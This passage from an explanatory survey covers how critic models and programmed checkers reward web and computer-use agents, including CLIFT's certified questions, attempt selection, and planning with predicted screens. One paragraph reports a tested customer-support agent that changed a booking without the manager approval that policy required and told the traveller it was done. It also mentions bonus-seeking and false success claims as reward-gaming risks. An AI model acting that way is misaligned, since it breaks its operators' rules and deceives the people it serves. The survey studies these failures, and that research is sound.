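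where polarity is +1 or −1. If "yes" is a good sign, the judge's averages are 0.8 and 0.3, and α is 0.04, the weight is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the lift contradicts a question's polarity, the method stops using the question.

A question can be reliable on one site and misleading on another, so the method keeps separate statistics for each page, each site and all sites together. It uses the most specific level that is certified. Every 60 training steps, the judge proposes three to five new questions that might separate good attempts from bad ones. For one group of web applications, the list grew from 281 questions to 992, of which only 44 ended up certified.

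The reward for a step is

reward = judge's score for the step + 0.15 × max(0, sum of the weights of questions answered "yes")

If the judge gives a step 0.4 and the weights sum to 0.5, the reward is 0.475. If they sum to −0.2, the reward stays at 0.4. Negative weights can offset positive ones, but the questions can never push the reward below the judge's score. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because the reward had collapsed in earlier versions that also allowed subtraction. If the judge wrongly rewards a step, the questions can still raise that reward, but the factor of 0.15 limits the increase.

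The method compares an attempt only with others that were on the same page at the same step. This makes the comparison fairer, because the agent faces different choices on different pages. But if no other attempt was on that page at that step, the agent learns nothing from that step of the attempt.

The team tested the agent on nine web applications with programmed checkers. It had trained on 1,886 other tasks for these applications.

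| Agent | Success rate | Average steps in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, no further training | 61.8% | 15.4 |
| Trained on one judge score per attempt | 64.7% | 18.5 |
| CLIFT | 72.6% | 16.0 |
| CLIFT, best of three attempts chosen with the questions | 74.6% | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | not reported |

The trained agent did better than the model that judged it, so a critic can be useful without being better than the agent at carrying out the task. The number of steps barely rose, which suggests that the agent didn't learn to visit extra pages just to collect bonuses.

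However, the questions are only one of three changes behind the 7.9-point gap between the second and third rows. CLIFT also uses the judge's scores for single steps and the page-by-page comparison, and the paper doesn't test the three separately, so it's unclear how much the questions contributed. They can add at most 0.15 to a step, so much of the gain may come from the other two changes.

### Choosing among attempts without a judge

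After training, the certified questions can help choose between finished attempts. The agent first makes an attempt with its most likely actions, then one or more retries with some randomness. For each attempt, the underlying model answers the questions page by page. It then compares the answers, actions and final pages of a retry with those of the first attempt, and votes three times. The retry replaces the first attempt only if it wins at least two votes.

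This choice improved the results in five of the nine applications and lowered them in none. In one email task, the agent had to change a profile name, create a coloured label and apply it to every contact in a group. The first attempt failed after 87 steps, and the method chose the retry, which succeeded in 25.

The questions can also help a model that never trained with them. Zhang and colleagues rewrote them for a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites and added new ones, including some about pages that block automated visitors. They checked the new list against a sample of attempts at these tasks that a judge had already labelled. GPT-5.5 then completed 49.7% of the tasks with one attempt, 57.3% when the method chose between two attempts, and 61.0% when it chose among four. Under a second judge, the rise was similar, from 52.0% to 61.7%.

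These are large gains for a method that doesn't change the agent. But the paper doesn't report how well GPT-5.5 would do if a model chose among the same four attempts without the questions. Some of the gain must come from having more attempts to choose from.

Selecting among several attempts also requires resetting the computer to the same state before each one. If the first attempt at renaming draft.txt succeeds, the next one won't find the file. If the task is to order a book, four attempts may buy four copies. For local files, a virtual machine can solve this by restoring a saved copy before each attempt and keeping only the chosen result. On live websites, the method is safe mainly for tasks that look something up.

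### Critics compared with programmed checkers

A developer who controls the software can replace the critic with a program that checks whether the task succeeded. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) copies websites so that an agent can practise without affecting the real ones. After each attempt, the checker queries the copy's database, and the agent learns from the successful attempts. The same attempt always gets the same verdict, and the agent can't change it by confidently claiming success.

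In *ThinkingBox*, Kundu and Milletari (2026) tested an open-weight Qwen model with 27 billion parameters as a customer-support agent in a simulated environment. In one task, a traveller wanted a cheaper hotel room, but company policy required a manager's approval first. The model changed the booking anyway in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller that everything was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning, with rewards based on checks of the records the agent left behind, it left the booking alone in all 20 attempts. Across 507 test tasks, the number it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

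A critic given only the final screen and the traveller's request would probably have rewarded the forbidden change. The checker had the right rule because someone had written it down. But this agent isn't shown to use a keyboard and mouse, and none of these experiments compares a critic with a checker by training the same agent on the same tasks with each. We therefore don't know what would be lost by replacing a checker with a critic on a desktop. Qi and colleagues' method is a reasonable compromise in which checkers label the critic's training data and grade the final test, and the critic scores the practice tasks in between.

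The experiments also differ in how much control the agent had:

| Experiment | Agent's actions | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP bonus in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* | Keys and mouse, plus crafting commands | Critic and game inventory |
| *SIMA 2*, main training | Raw keys and mouse | Programmed checks |
| *SIMA 2*, practice in ASKA | Raw keys and mouse | Critic |
| *ZeroGUI* | Click and type commands | Critic |
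| Sumyk and Kosovan | Click, type, scroll and drag commands | Critic |
| *WebRL* | Commands with numbered elements | Critic |
| *CLIFT* | Commands with numbered elements | Critic |

The clearest successes for critics are in the last four rows. That may be enough for most office work, since a click command can reach anything a mouse can. Raw input matters for games, drawing and other tasks where timing or the pointer's path affects the result. For those tasks, the main evidence that a critic can train an agent is the practice in ASKA, which started with an agent already trained using programmed checks.

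### Using a critic to choose actions

A critic can also influence an agent without changing its policy. Before each step, the policy could propose several actions, and the critic could pick the most promising one. The critic would have to judge each action before seeing its result. *CUARewardBench* counts an action as correct if it raises the chance that the attempt will succeed, which is close to what a value function estimates.

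Suppose the policy proposes one good and one bad action, a critic approves or rejects each, and a coin toss decides if both get the same verdict. If the critic's errors on the two actions are independent, this procedure picks the good one with probability (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's index. GLM-4.5V's results in that benchmark, with the strict prompt, correspond to a J of about 0.34, so it would pick correctly 67% of the time. The benchmark deliberately includes bad actions that look reasonable, and newer models should do better. But a policy that already chose correctly 80% of the time would get worse if this critic could overrule it.

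Selecting attempts for imitation is easier, because the critic can use the outcome of each one. *OpAgent* (2026) trains a web agent with reinforcement learning and adds the highest-reward attempts to the data for its next round of imitation. If the critic rejects half of the real successes, the agent has fewer examples to imitate but doesn't learn anything false from the rejected ones.

The critic can also judge an action before the agent takes it, if another model predicts the result. In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues train a language model to predict the next web page from the current page and an action. The agent can then practise on predicted pages instead of a real website. *WebSynthesis* (2025) uses such a model to guide a tree search over sequences of actions, which it turns into training examples.

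For planning, the policy might propose three actions, and the model would predict the screen after each. The policy would then propose three more actions for each predicted screen, and so on. Planning four steps ahead this way gives 81 sequences and requires 120 predicted screens. The critic scores the 81 final screens, and the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the new screen. Nair and colleagues' robot planned in a similar way with predicted camera images. On a computer, the main advantage is that the agent can evaluate an action such as deleting a file before carrying it out.

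The plan depends on accurate predictions, though. If each predicted screen is right 90% of the time, a sequence of four is entirely right only 66% of the time. The model can also predict a screen that shows final.txt when the real program would show an error message, and the critic could not detect the mistake.
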